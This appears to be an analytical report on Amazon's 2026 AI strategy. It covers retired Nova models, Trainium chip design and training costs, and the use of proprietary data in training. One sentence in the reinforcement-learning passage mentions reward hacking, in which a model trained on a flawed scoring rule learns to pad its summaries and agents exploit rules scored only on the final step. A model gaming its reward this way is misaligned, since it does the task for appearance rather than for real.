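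| Model or service | Purpose | Position in late July 2026 | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Complex reasoning | Legacy, due to end September 14 | Amazon |
| Nova Canvas | Generating images | Legacy, due to end September 30 | Amazon |
| Nova Reel | Generating video | Legacy, due to end September 30 | Amazon |
| Nova 2 Omni | Text, images, video and speech in one model | Maintained but not improved, no end date | Unnamed employees |
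| Nova 2 Lite | Everyday text, image and video tasks | Continuing | Amazon |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Spoken conversation | Continuing | Amazon |
| Nova Forge | Building custom models | Continuing | Amazon |
| Nova Act | Operating websites | Continuing | Amazon |

Nova 2 Pro does not feature in The Next Web's account of either the models Amazon was dropping or those it was keeping.

Several reports conflated the two procedures. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, for example, says the affected models would stay online for existing customers. That was true of Premier for another seven weeks and of Canvas and Reel for another nine. In November, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* listed Canvas, Reel and the first version of Sonic among the models AWS had switched off. Premier was on neither that list nor the list of coming retirements, so it's unclear whether AWS retired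 it on schedule. No other Nova model had a retirement date.

Some of these retirements were routine. AWS was also retiring older models from Anthropic and Meta, Amazon already had a replacement for the first Sonic in Nova 2 Sonic, and Premier was weaker than Nova 2 Pro. But none of the Nova 2 models generated video, so by retiring Reel, Amazon was dropping a kind of model that Prasad had given as a reason for having its own models.

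If the employees were right, Amazon's decision to stop developing Omni was a clearer change of plan. The company had presented Omni as one of its four new models less than eight months earlier, and most customers could not yet use it when development stopped.

### Retreat or concentration

Much of the press described the events of July as a defeat. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, called the models "a bust". The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* went further, concluding that Amazon "has stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself" and would make its money by selling AI and infrastructure. The article also says that DeSantis took over after Luan left, when he actually took over two months earlier. This error makes the merger look like an attempt to rescue an organisation that had lost both its leaders.

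Amazon's spokespeople rejected this, telling PYMNTS in *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* that the company's commitment to advanced models was "as strong as it's ever been". Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon réorganise ses équipes IA et réduit ses effectifs* likewise describes the changes as a refocusing of investment more than a withdrawal from AI.

The company's assurances are weak evidence, since nearly any company would say the same after closing a lab, and they were also general. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* reports that a spokesperson, asked by Reuters about the Business Insider report, said Amazon would support the Nova models its customers relied on and invest in frontier research. That statement is consistent with the employees' account of KTLO mode and of people and computing power moving to Abbeel, but doesn't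 confirm either part of it.

The dates show that Amazon didn't give up on its June forecast in July. AWS began retiring Premier, Canvas and Reel in March, three months before DeSantis made the forecast, and new customers could no longer sign up for Premier by the time of the CNBC interview. DeSantis had been narrowing the range since early in his tenure and was already doing so when he made the forecast. In the same interview, according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*, he said that Amazon aimed to build one of the "most capable intelligent models out there", an unlikely goal for a company that was giving up on competing.

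Later events also support the concentration reading. Business Insider's sources had said that the new flagship model would appear at re:Invent, possibly under the Nova name. FMR did release the model at the conference, on December 1, but called it Ergo. Because the sources were right about the date, the rest of their account, including the transfer of resources, is more believable. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) identifies Ergo as the first model from a team that Amazon had assembled 11 months earlier.

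So Amazon narrowed its AI work. It gave up generating video and closed a site for agent research, but kept trying to build a leading language model. It's less clear whether it put more effort into that model than before, because Amazon has not published how many people or chips Abbeel gained, or how many the AGI organisation lost in total. FMR could have grown while the whole effort shrank.

The July cuts probably came too late to affect Ergo much. It was four months from release, and DeSantis has said Amazon must decide what it wants from a model at least a year ahead. People and computing power that moved to FMR that summer could have helped with the last stages of Ergo's training, but they could do more for its successor. That model would have to arrive within about a year to count towards the June 2027 forecast.

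Relying on a single flagship model is risky because a disappointing one can set the company back a year, whereas one weak model among several is a setback in only one market. Amazon is also asking businesses to build on its next model soon after making users of Canvas and Reel rebuild what they had. As eWeek pointed out, neither Forge nor Act can replace an image or video generator. Those customers had to look elsewhere in Bedrock's catalogue or leave it.

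## Custom chips: how Trainium could help

Amazon hopes that Trainium, the AI chip designed by its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, will make computing for frontier models cheaper. Andy Jassy has said that Trainium's price-performance, the computing it does per dollar, is 30 to 40% better than that of comparable hardware. The comparison is mainly with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which most AI developers use.

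### What an AI chip does

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. In each of its many layers, it multiplies the grid of numbers that represents the text by grids of parameters. Each number in the result is a sum of many products. A chip can compute thousands of these sums at the same time because they don't depend on one another.

Trainium3, the current generation, has eight cores. At the centre of each, according to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, is a grid of 128 by 128 small calculating units, which engineers call a systolic array. It multiplies two matrices like this:

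1. The core loads a block of one matrix into the grid, so that every unit holds a few of its numbers.
2. It streams the other matrix across the grid. Each unit multiplies the numbers passing through it by the ones it holds, and the grid adds up the products.
3. The finished sums go into a small memory next to the grid, ready for the next operation.

The core saves time by fetching a number once and using it in many multiplications. Other parts of the core do the remaining work, such as computing the exponentials used to calculate how much each earlier word matters in a transformer.

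The grid is only useful if numbers reach it fast enough. Each core has 32 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast memory built into the chip. The parameters of a large model don't fit there, so they sit in 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is in separate stacks beside the processor and is slower to reach.

In training, a chip processes many tokens together and can use each parameter it fetches many times, so arithmetic speed matters most. In inference, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each token of the answer, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

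Large models also need many chips, which constantly exchange results. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, a study for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), explains that Trainium has separate cores for this communication. On Nvidia's GPUs, communication and calculation compete for the same cores, so programmers have to balance them by hand.

### From Trainium2 to Trainium3

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. BF16, the usual format for training, uses 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses eight. With fewer bits, a chip can do more multiplications per second and move less data, but it rounds more coarsely, which can spoil a training run if the engineers aren't careful. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. The figures below come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* and *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*.

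| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed per chip | 1.30 petaflops | 2.52 petaflops | 1.9 times |
| BF16 speed per chip | 0.67 petaflops | 0.67 petaflops | None |
| High-bandwidth memory per chip | 96 GB | 144 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory speed per chip | 2.9 TB a second | 4.9 TB a second | 1.7 times |
| Speed of links to other chips | 1.28 TB a second | 2.56 TB a second | 2 times |
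| Chips in the largest linked system | 64 | 144 | 2.25 times |
| FP8 speed of that system | 83 petaflops | 362 petaflops | 4.4 times |

The last row shows the 4.4-fold improvement that Amazon advertised. More than half of it comes from adding chips to the system, because each chip is only about twice as fast in FP8.

The chips are no faster in BF16. Patel and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade-off in which Annapurna left BF16 speed unchanged so it could double FP8 speed within the same silicon area and power budget. That suits expert teams like Anthropic's, which can train in FP8, but the average developer only knows how to train in BF16 and so gains no arithmetic speed from the new chip.

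Trainium3 doesn't beat Nvidia on raw speed, so Amazon's case for it rests on the cost of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists Nvidia's GB300 system at 360 FP8 petaflops, nearly identical to Amazon's, but Amazon's system needs 144 chips to match Nvidia's 72 GPUs. Nvidia's system is also nearly twice as fast in BF16 and three times as fast in four-bit formats.

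It also rests partly on electricity, and Amazon's figures on this are confusing. In the summary of its launch statement, Amazon claims that Trainium3 has four times the energy efficiency of Trainium2 systems, but further down it claims 40% better efficiency than "previous generations". The difference matters to anyone who shares DeSantis's worry about how much power AI uses.

Amazon put Trainium3 on sale in December 2025, announcing its general availability at re:Invent (*Trainium3 UltraServers now available*, 2025). Jassy gave a slightly later date in his April 2026 shareholder letter, writing that the chip had "just started shipping at the start of 2026". Both dates can be right if volume deliveries began a few weeks after the launch. In February, Amazon reported that customers were already using Trainium3 for live work. The chip had therefore been on sale for about six months when DeSantis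 was interviewed in June 2026, and any report from that month that says it will launch "later this year" is wrong.

The next chip, Trainium4, will come too late for his forecast, which runs to June 2027. Jassy wrote in April 2026 that Trainium4 was about 18 months from broad availability, which means roughly October 2027. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that Trainium4 has already exceeded its performance goals, but also gives 2027 as its launch year. Amazon will therefore have to train any model that meets the forecast on the chips it has now.

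### Mixture of experts and the links between chips

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. Many of the largest models now use a design called mixture of experts instead. Parts of the model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The developer can then give the model a huge number of parameters without using all of them for every token.

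*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Ergo, for example, as a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion, or 5%, are active for any one token. Its router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert handles every token.

Using only some experts for each token reduces the arithmetic, but the model still needs memory for all its parameters. At one byte each, 1.1 trillion parameters would nearly fill the high-bandwidth memory of eight Trainium3 chips, leaving almost no working space. Engineers therefore put different experts on different chips. The system sends each token's numbers to the chips that hold its chosen experts, waits for them to calculate, and collects the results. It does this for thousands of tokens at once, in one layer after another, so nearly every chip must send data to nearly every other,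 a pattern called all-to-all communication.

Trainium2's layout was badly suited to that. Its largest system arranges 64 chips as a torus, a 4 by 4 by 4 grid whose opposite edges connect, and each chip has direct links only to its six nearest neighbours. A message to a more distant chip passes through the ones in between, crossing about three links on average and six at worst, and takes up capacity on each. Chips also exchange up to 1,024 gigabytes a second within a server, but only 256 with chips in neighbouring servers. Patel and colleagues found that such a network gets congested as the system handles more text at a time and the messages grow from about 16 kilobytes to a megabyte.

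In Trainium3's new layout, chips send their messages through switches, devices that pass data from any incoming link to any outgoing one. AWS calls this all-to-all connectivity and says it particularly suits mixture-of-experts models. The first version fell slightly short of that because its switches had too few ports to reach every chip directly. According to Patel and colleagues, a message could need three hops in a 64-chip system and four in a 144-chip one. They expected the added delay to be small, and the new layout avoids the congestion of the torus. Larger switches, which Amazon can fit later, reduce the number of hops to one within each rack of the 64-chip system.

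Switches cost money and do little for dense models, which seldom need all-to-all communication, so a torus can still be the better buy for those models. Most models also don't need the largest systems. Patel and colleagues estimate that 64 chips are plenty for running a mixture-of-experts model of two or three trillion parameters, and that 144 become worthwhile above about four trillion.

They expected most of the Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to go into the 64-chip system, which delivers 161 petaflops. This system is air-cooled, so Amazon can install it in existing data centres without adding liquid cooling. The 362-petaflop machine that Amazon publicises is less common.

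### The cost of a training run

A simple rule gives a good estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the rest are left out of the count.

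Chips never run at their advertised speed for long, since they spend part of the time waiting for memory or for each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that they actually achieve. The cost then follows in four steps, shown here for a model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

1. **Operations.** 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴.
2. **Useful speed of one chip.** 2.5 petaflops × 40% utilisation = 1 petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second.
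3. **Chip-time.** 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 6 billion chip-seconds, or about 1.7 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would finish in a week.
4. **Cost.** At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, about $3.3 million.

The result depends heavily on the second step. The chip's speed is 2.5 petaflops in FP8 but only 0.67 in BF16. Patel and colleagues give AWS's own utilisation figures, which are for BF16. On mixture-of-experts models, code written by hand for the chip can reach upwards of 40%, while standard software reached 20 to 30% when Trainium3 launched. In FP8, 40% may be harder to reach, because faster arithmetic leaves the chip waiting for data more often.

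| Number format | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 40% | 1.7 million | $3.3 million |
| BF16 | 40% | 6.2 million | $12.4 million |
| BF16 | 25% | 9.9 million | $19.9 million |

The same model on the same chips can cost six times as much if the team is less skilled at using them.

Even $20 million is far below the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that DeSantis said a frontier-scale model costs. The formula covers only one successful run of the main training stage. Developers also pay for small experiments to choose the design, failed runs, post-training, data and staff.

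### What a 30 to 40% advantage saves

A 30% advantage in price-performance cuts the bill by 23%, not 30%, because if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much work, the same work costs 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77% as much. A 40% advantage saves 29%. If the $3.3 million run in the example already reflects an advantage in this range, it would cost between $4.3 million and $4.7 million on the competing chips, so Trainium saves $1.0 million to $1.3 million. On a whole project that would need $300 million of computing at the competitor's prices, it saves about $69 million to $86 million.

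Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion on capital investments in 2026 and could afford either bill. The advantage is more useful to its researchers as extra computing, because the same budget buys 30 to 40% more experiments or a longer training run. But that gain is small next to the sixfold range in the table above, so a rival with more expensive chips and better engineers could easily come out ahead.

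Jassy's figure has also referred to several different comparisons. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) claimed that Trainium2 had 30 to 40% better price-performance than the GPUs AWS was then renting out. In his April 2026 letter, Jassy said that Trainium2 was about 30% better than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 was 30 to 40% better than Trainium2. In October he said that the latest Trainium was 30 to 40% better than comparable hardware, according to Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview.

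Combined, the two gains in the letter would put Trainium3's price-performance about 70 to 80% ahead of the GPUs that Trainium2 competed with. The October figure is much lower, presumably because Nvidia's chips improved as well. If so, Amazon's lead has stayed about the same through two generations of chips rather than grown, which is still respectable against a company with Nvidia's resources.

Amazon also makes bigger claims, including that customers such as Anthropic have cut their training costs by up to 50% compared with alternatives. That is the best case, and Amazon picked the customers. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by using Amazon's custom chips, but that total includes savings from Graviton, a general-purpose processor that isn't used to train models.

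For Amazon itself, most of the financial benefit is in inference. In his letter, Jassy projects that Trainium will eventually save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year", as GeekWire's *Not on a hunch* reports, and add several percentage points to operating margin compared with running inference on other companies' chips.

### Running models faster

Independent tests support Amazon's claims about inference. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (November 2026) replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on Trainium3 and its competitors for SemiAnalysis. They compared how much work each chip did per dollar spent owning and running it, at a range of response speeds. Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 at every speed, and only Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin did better. Trainium3's weak point was the delay before the first token of an answer.

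Amazon's chip designers taught the testers about the architecture and helped validate their experiments on the chip. Their help probably let Trainium3 perform at its best, but SemiAnalysis publishes its benchmark code, so competitors can check the method. The tests did not measure the cost of training.

On December 1, 2026, Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, a system that addresses the slowest part of inference. During inference, a model processes the prompt, which engineers call prefill, and then generates the answer, which they call decode. Prefill keeps the calculating units busy, but decode leaves them partly idle.

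Ergo has 55 billion active parameters. If each takes up one byte, the system has to read 55 gigabytes to write one token for a single user. The memory of one Trainium3 chip delivers 4.9 terabytes a second, enough for about 90 tokens, while its calculating units could do the arithmetic for nearly 23,000. Spreading the model across more chips adds their memory speeds together, and several users' requests can share some of the reading. But when the system is serving only one user, most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

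Trainium3SR uses Trainium3 for prefill and a new chip for decode. The new chip keeps its data in on-chip SRAM, so the parameters travel a much shorter distance. Dotson compares using ordinary memory to going down the street for the mail, and the new design to having the mailbox attached to the house. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so running a large model from it requires many chips. The SRAM in Trainium3's cores, for example, holds less than a five-hundredth as much as the chip's high-bandwidth memory.

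Amazon says that Ergo generates about 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone, more than twice the speed of models with similar abilities, and up to 2,200 with Trainium3SR. At those speeds, generating 100,000 tokens for a programming job would take 45 seconds with Trainium3SR, instead of a little over four minutes. But 2,200 is a peak speed, and an agent also has to wait for other things, such as code tests.

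*Amazon takes aim at giants in bet on cheaper AI* (Fried, 2026) quotes no one outside Amazon on the speed figures, and few customers can check them yet because the system is in limited preview. Amazon plans to add capacity over the next few months and to offer the same speed-up for other companies' models.

Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Fried that speed can also improve a model's results. An agent works in a loop, producing something, testing it and correcting it, and a faster model can repeat this loop more often in the same time. The extra attempts help when the model can recognise a good answer, for example because a program passes its tests, but they help less when it can't solve the problem or can't tell whether it has.

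Cheap, fast inference also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt each task many times, and each attempt requires inference. Amazon would benefit most from this in post-training.

Jassy's main argument for Trainium is that cheaper inference would increase demand. He said in the October interview that most companies' important software still didn't use AI models because inference was too expensive, and that costs would have to fall tenfold before this changed. If each new chip generation did 40% more work per dollar, a tenfold improvement would take about seven generations, so most of the improvement will have to come from more efficient models and software.

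### Designing chips and models together

DeSantis thinks progress will be faster if chip designers and model designers share their plans early. In his Paris talk in June 2026, he said that if model designers don't know what a future chip will be good at, they can't start the necessary research until it arrives, and then "you're waiting months and months", as Amazon quotes him. If they do know, each side can improve the other's work, producing a "flywheel of better models, better chips, lower cost, and better efficiency."

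Trainium3 illustrates the first half of this argument, because all of its extra arithmetic speed is in the low-precision formats. A team that had spent 2025 learning to train in FP8 could do roughly twice as much arithmetic per chip as soon as Trainium3 arrived. Any other team would have had to learn low-precision training before it got any of that increase.

The chip's design also doesn't match how some labs now train their models. Patel and colleagues report that by late 2025, some leading Western labs were already using Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, for part of their training without a noticeable loss of quality. Trainium3 can't calculate in that format directly. It supports a different four-bit format that rounds more coarsely and runs no faster than FP8. Amazon plans to give Trainium4 at least six times Trainium3's four-bit speed, but model builders who want to train in four-bit formats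 before late 2027 have a reason to use Nvidia.

The best evidence that close cooperation works comes from Anthropic. Its engineers write their own low-level code for Trainium, and Patel and colleagues describe how Amazon adapted its priorities to Anthropic's needs. Amazon produced mostly 64-chip Trainium2 systems because Anthropic's models needed the larger size. It also put off a feature that ordinary researchers wanted, because Anthropic had no use for it.

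This supports DeSantis's point about sharing plans. But Anthropic got much of the benefit as a customer, which weakens the case that Amazon's model builders gain a special advantage by working under the same boss as the chip designers.

There is less evidence from Amazon's own models. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's design "very conservative" and found hardly anything in it newer than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. They did find one choice made with hardware in mind. Inside its experts, Ergo uses a simple function, max(0, x)², where most open models use a more complicated one called SwiGLU. This removes one matrix multiplication and gives programmers more ways to speed up the rest. But the function isn't specific to Trainium, and Nvidia's Nemotron models use it too. Ergo's speed on Trainium3 is better evidence, though a good chip and careful programming could produce it without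 any early exchange of plans.

Amazon also points to startups building world models, which simulate physical surroundings instead of writing text. It says these startups achieve nearly twice the industry's average computing efficiency on Trainium. Because they are outside companies, their results show that the chip is good for this kind of work, but not that Amazon's chip and model teams have helped each other.

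It may be too early to see much effect from merging Amazon's chip and model groups. Jassy combined them in December 2025, after Trainium3 had gone on sale and Amazon had announced its goals for Trainium4. The merged organisation can adapt its models to those chips, but a chip that the model builders helped plan from the beginning is still years away.

### The limits of cheaper chips

Anthropic already shares any advantage that Trainium brings, and OpenAI has also agreed to buy Trainium capacity. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon intends to sell Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, as 鲍 reports. DeSantis's organisation would then also be selling chips to developers of models that compete with its own.

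Strong demand for the chips also makes them less of a bargain for Amazon's own researchers. By April 2026, Jassy wrote, Trainium2 had largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed and customers had reserved much of Trainium4. When Abbeel's team uses a chip that a customer would have rented, Amazon loses the rent, so the real cost to the company is closer to the market price than to the cost of making the chip. But Amazon decides who gets the chips, and in a shortage, giving its own researchers priority may be worth more than any discount.

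The second obstacle is CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for Nvidia's GPUs. A company that has built its systems on CUDA has to adapt and retest them before it can switch. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia's strongest protection comes from the millions of outside developers who have added to CUDA over the years.

Trainium used to be hard to use by comparison. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free toolkit, and until late 2025 PyTorch ran on Trainium only through an awkward intermediate layer that lacked several standard features. Even when Trainium3 launched, the software split each chip into at least four parts, and a program could use only 36 of the chip's 144 gigabytes of memory. Researchers had to divide up medium-sized models that would have fit whole on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes.

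Amazon has responded by improving the software. In December 2025 it announced direct support for PyTorch and said it would make most of the code open source. Some of its tools were already good. Anthropic's head of performance has said publicly that analysing how fast programs run is far easier on Trainium than on Nvidia's GPUs. A year later, Chen and colleagues wrote that software was no longer the huge challenge it had been. Herrera points out that CUDA also matters less for inference, because customers there care more about price.

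CUDA is a bigger threat to Amazon's chip sales than to its models. Amazon can tell its own engineers to write for Trainium, and Annapurna's designers can help them. Researchers who join from other labs may have spent years on Nvidia's chips, though, and will need time to become productive. Amazon hasn't moved exclusively to Trainium. It used a mix of chips, including Trainium, for Ergo's post-training, and at re:Invent it boasted of hosting the largest Nvidia clusters while promoting its own hardware. It is also designing Trainium4 to work with Nvidia's NVLink so that the two companies' chips can share racks.

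"We have a strong partnership with NVIDIA," Jassy wrote in his April letter, adding that some customers will always choose NVIDIA's chips. He expects Trainium to follow the path of Graviton, which Amazon introduced in 2018, when nearly all of its customers' general computing ran on Intel processors. Graviton offers up to 40% better price-performance than Intel-type processors, and 98% of AWS's 1,000 largest computing customers now use it. Graviton's success is a good reason to expect Trainium to sell. It is weaker evidence that Amazon can build a frontier model, because a processor can succeed by running customers' existing programs more cheaply.

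The most serious limit is that chips don't provide the knowledge needed to train a good model. Anthropic has used more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips to train Claude, which was well ahead of Nova, so the chips were good enough for a frontier model and their quality can't have been what held Nova back. The number of chips may have mattered, because Prasad's group was dividing its supply among so many projects. The rest of the gap must have come from the choice of data, the training methods and the skill of the people using them.

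More computing helps researchers find better methods, since they can try more ideas and learn sooner which ones fail. A team with 40% more computing can run seven experiments for every five its rival runs. But the rival is still ahead if it already knows what half of those experiments would show. Xie and colleagues thought Abbeel's group had its priorities right with Ergo, and praised the group for avoiding fancy designs and concentrating on its data.

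## Proprietary data: what it can add to a model

The private records of Amazon's businesses are the only part of its catch-up plan that Anthropic and OpenAI don't share. These records are clearly useful to Amazon's shops and warehouses, but it's much less clear that they can make a general-purpose model better at programming or science.

### What Amazon holds and what it uses

Amazon's shops have collected about three decades of searches, purchases, returns and conversations with customer service. The product pages and reviews are public, so other developers may already have copies, but the rest is private. Amazon's warehouses record the movements of goods and robots, and Alexa receives spoken requests from people's homes. Its engineers also write a great deal of private software and design chips at Annapurna Labs. The company runs One Medical, a chain of doctors' clinics. Amazon therefore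 already does many of the jobs that a business might want an AI agent to do.

Some of this data is more useful for other kinds of models than for language models. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, which learns to predict where warehouse robots will go next. Amazon announced DeepFleet along with the deployment of its millionth robot, and its researchers reasonably consider the data from those robots an advantage. But DeepFleet is a separate model, and records of robots' positions would do little to help a language model fix software.

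Alexa's recordings are closer to what a language model needs. In 2023 Dave Limp, who then ran Amazon's devices business, said people who chose a more customised Alexa would be volunteering their conversations for training, according to *Amazon will use real user conversations to train Alexa's AI model*. But much of what people say to a voice assistant is a short command to play a song or set a timer, which may be partly why former Alexa employees complained to *Fortune* about a shortage of suitable data.

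Amazon has published little about which of its records go into its language models. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* lists what the company may use: licensed and proprietary datasets, synthetic data (material that other models generate), open-source datasets and public web pages. It says these may sometimes contain personal information. Amazon's disclosure of the same title, which covers voice assistants and shopping, has nearly the same wording. Amazon probably published both documents because of a California law. *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), by the law firm Weil, explains that the law requires companies to publish information about their training datasets from January 2026.

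Stanford University's *Amazon Transparency Report* contains Amazon's answers to a request from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models for more detail about the Nova models. The company said it crawls the web, licenses data, generates some with models and has people write or label more. It wouldn't name the products whose usage data it trains on, or say what proportions of the training data are shopping pages, news and code. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Amazon's private data, if any, went into Nova.

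The only licence Amazon named was with *The New York Times*, and it lets Amazon train its own foundation models on the newspaper's content. Amazon does not disclose what it pays for licensed data. News articles give a model well-edited writing about recent events, but a rival with enough money can sign similar deals with publishers.

### Customers' data

Businesses also keep enormous amounts of data on AWS's computers, but AWS promises not to train foundation models on what they send through Bedrock or share it with the companies that supply the models. When a customer adapts a model, AWS makes a private copy for that customer. Bedrock doesn't store prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, though an automated system checks them for abuse.

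The rules differ for people who use Nova through Amazon's own website. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it keeps those conversations and uses them to develop and improve its services, including AI models.

AWS needs the Bedrock policy because few companies would send confidential documents to a supplier that might train on them. The policy also means that being a leading cloud provider doesn't directly give Amazon better training data. The same is true of Nova Forge, the service for building custom models, because the customer's data and the finished model stay in the customer's account. Amazon can still learn about methods from such work. For example, MIT's computer science laboratory helped it improve the settings for teaching Nova an unfamiliar programming language.

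### How data enters a model

In its simplest form, each step of training changes a parameter like this:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The slope is how quickly the model's error rises as the parameter increases, so subtracting it moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step, so the same document changes the model more when the rate is high. Developers usually raise the rate at the start of training, keep it high for a long time, then lower it towards zero. They call the last phase annealing and often save their best data for it.

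At re:Invent in December 2025, Mark Andrews of AWS used a medical example to explain the order of the training stages. A model might train on *Gray's Anatomy* in pre-training, specialist material about skin diseases in mid-training, and one dermatology company's treatment protocols in fine-tuning (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*).

Pre-training uses the most text, often trillions of tokens, and nobody has to label it because the next token serves as the correct answer. The model learns language, facts and some ability to reason. A company with a very large private archive can add it at this stage, and the model then learns its specialist vocabulary along with everything else. The main drawbacks are the amount of text and computing required. AWS also removes duplicates, because a model may give repeatedText too much weight or reproduce it word for word, which would be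 serious if the text were customers' records.

Mid-training works the same way on a smaller and more selective collection. Karan Bhandarkar, a product manager for Forge, recommended it for moderate amounts of text, especially examples that show how an expert reasons through a problem or uses a software tool. Developers use a lower learning rate at this stage to preserve what the model has already learned, but if they set it too low, the model learns little from the new material.

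Supervised fine-tuning requires examples of requests paired with good answers. Training on these examples mostly changes how the model behaves, such as the format it answers in or when it looks something up. The developer can adjust a small set of parameters, which takes little computing power, or all of them, which teaches the model more about the subject but is more likely to weaken its other abilities. A related method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. AWS's *Advanced fine-tuning techniques for multi-agent orchestration* explains that this method adjusts the model from those preferences without a separate model to score the answers.

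For reinforcement learning, the developer needs tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge* distinguishes two kinds of scoring. With verifiable rewards, code checks the result, for instance by running a program's tests. With AI feedback, a second language model judges the result, which is useful for outputs such as summaries that have no single right answer.

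A model trained on a bad scoring rule learns bad habits. Bhandarkar described a rule that gives a four-sentence summary 2 out of 10 and an eight-sentence summary 8 out of 10. He meant it to illustrate subjective scoring, but a model trained on it would learn to pad its summaries. Agents can exploit such rules in more ways because they take many steps and the score may depend only on the last one.

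Amazon's operations look most promising as training material at this stage. Rohit Prasad told an audience in Seattle in 2025 that Amazon was using its internal services and applications as "reinforcement learning gyms", according to GeekWire. In a gym, a model can attempt a task and find out whether it succeeded, which it can't do with a record of what somebody bought. Prasad gave the example of upgrading old programs to newer versions of Java, which is tedious but useful work. It makes a good training task because a computer can check whether the upgraded program still works.

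Some data, such as prices and stock levels, is best left out of training because it changes constantly, and a model that memorised it would soon be wrong. The model can instead look it up when somebody asks, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This improves the answers without changing the model's parameters, and a rival's model can use this technique just as well if Amazon gives it access to the data.

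### Nova Forge and catastrophic forgetting

With Nova Forge, other companies can add their data during pre-training, mid-training or post-training. A customer starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters that Amazon saved at the end of one of these stages. Amazon reports that DeSantis calls the resulting custom models "Novellas".

Bhandarkar argued that the early checkpoints set Forge apart from open-weight models. Developers usually release an open-weight base model after annealing, when the learning rate has fallen. To train that model on a large new subject, a company has to raise the rate again, which disturbs what the model has already learned. Amazon's pre-training checkpoint comes from before annealing. Prasad likewise said that companies could add their data when the model's "learning capacity is highest", according to *Amazon’s bet that AI benchmarks don’t matter*.

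Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of old abilities as it learns new ones. It happens because a model uses the same parameters for different tasks, such as sorting customer complaints and doing algebra. Training it only on complaints can ruin its algebra, and nothing corrects the damage because the training error doesn't measure algebra.

Forge's remedy is to mix the customer's data with some of Amazon's own training data. Suppose that a quarter of the mixture comes from Amazon. The slope in the formula then becomes, roughly:

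slope = 0.75 × slope on customer's data + 0.25 × slope on Amazon's data

If the slope for one parameter is −4 on the customer's data and +8 on Amazon's, training on the customer's data alone pushes the parameter up quickly. The mixture gives a slope of −3 + 2 = −1, so the parameter moves a quarter as far. The model learns the new task more slowly but loses less of its general ability.

AWS's team in China measured this trade-off in *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence*, published in March 2026. They trained Nova 2 Lite on 14,511 customer reviews to sort comments into 1,420 categories, and tested it on 861 others. They also trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same reviews. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the right categories and penalises it for adding wrong ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of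 general knowledge.

| Model | Training data | F1 on customer comments | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | None added | 0.39 | 75% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Customer reviews only | 0.55 | 47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 75% reviews, 25% Amazon's data | 0.50 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B | None added | 0.39 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B | Customer reviews only | 0.55 | 0.4% |

Mixing preserved nearly all of Nova's general knowledge but reduced its improvement on the task by about a third. No single model achieved both a 17-point gain in F1 and a near-normal MMLU score, although AWS credits data mixing with both in its summary. The 17-point gain came from the version AWS trained without mixing.

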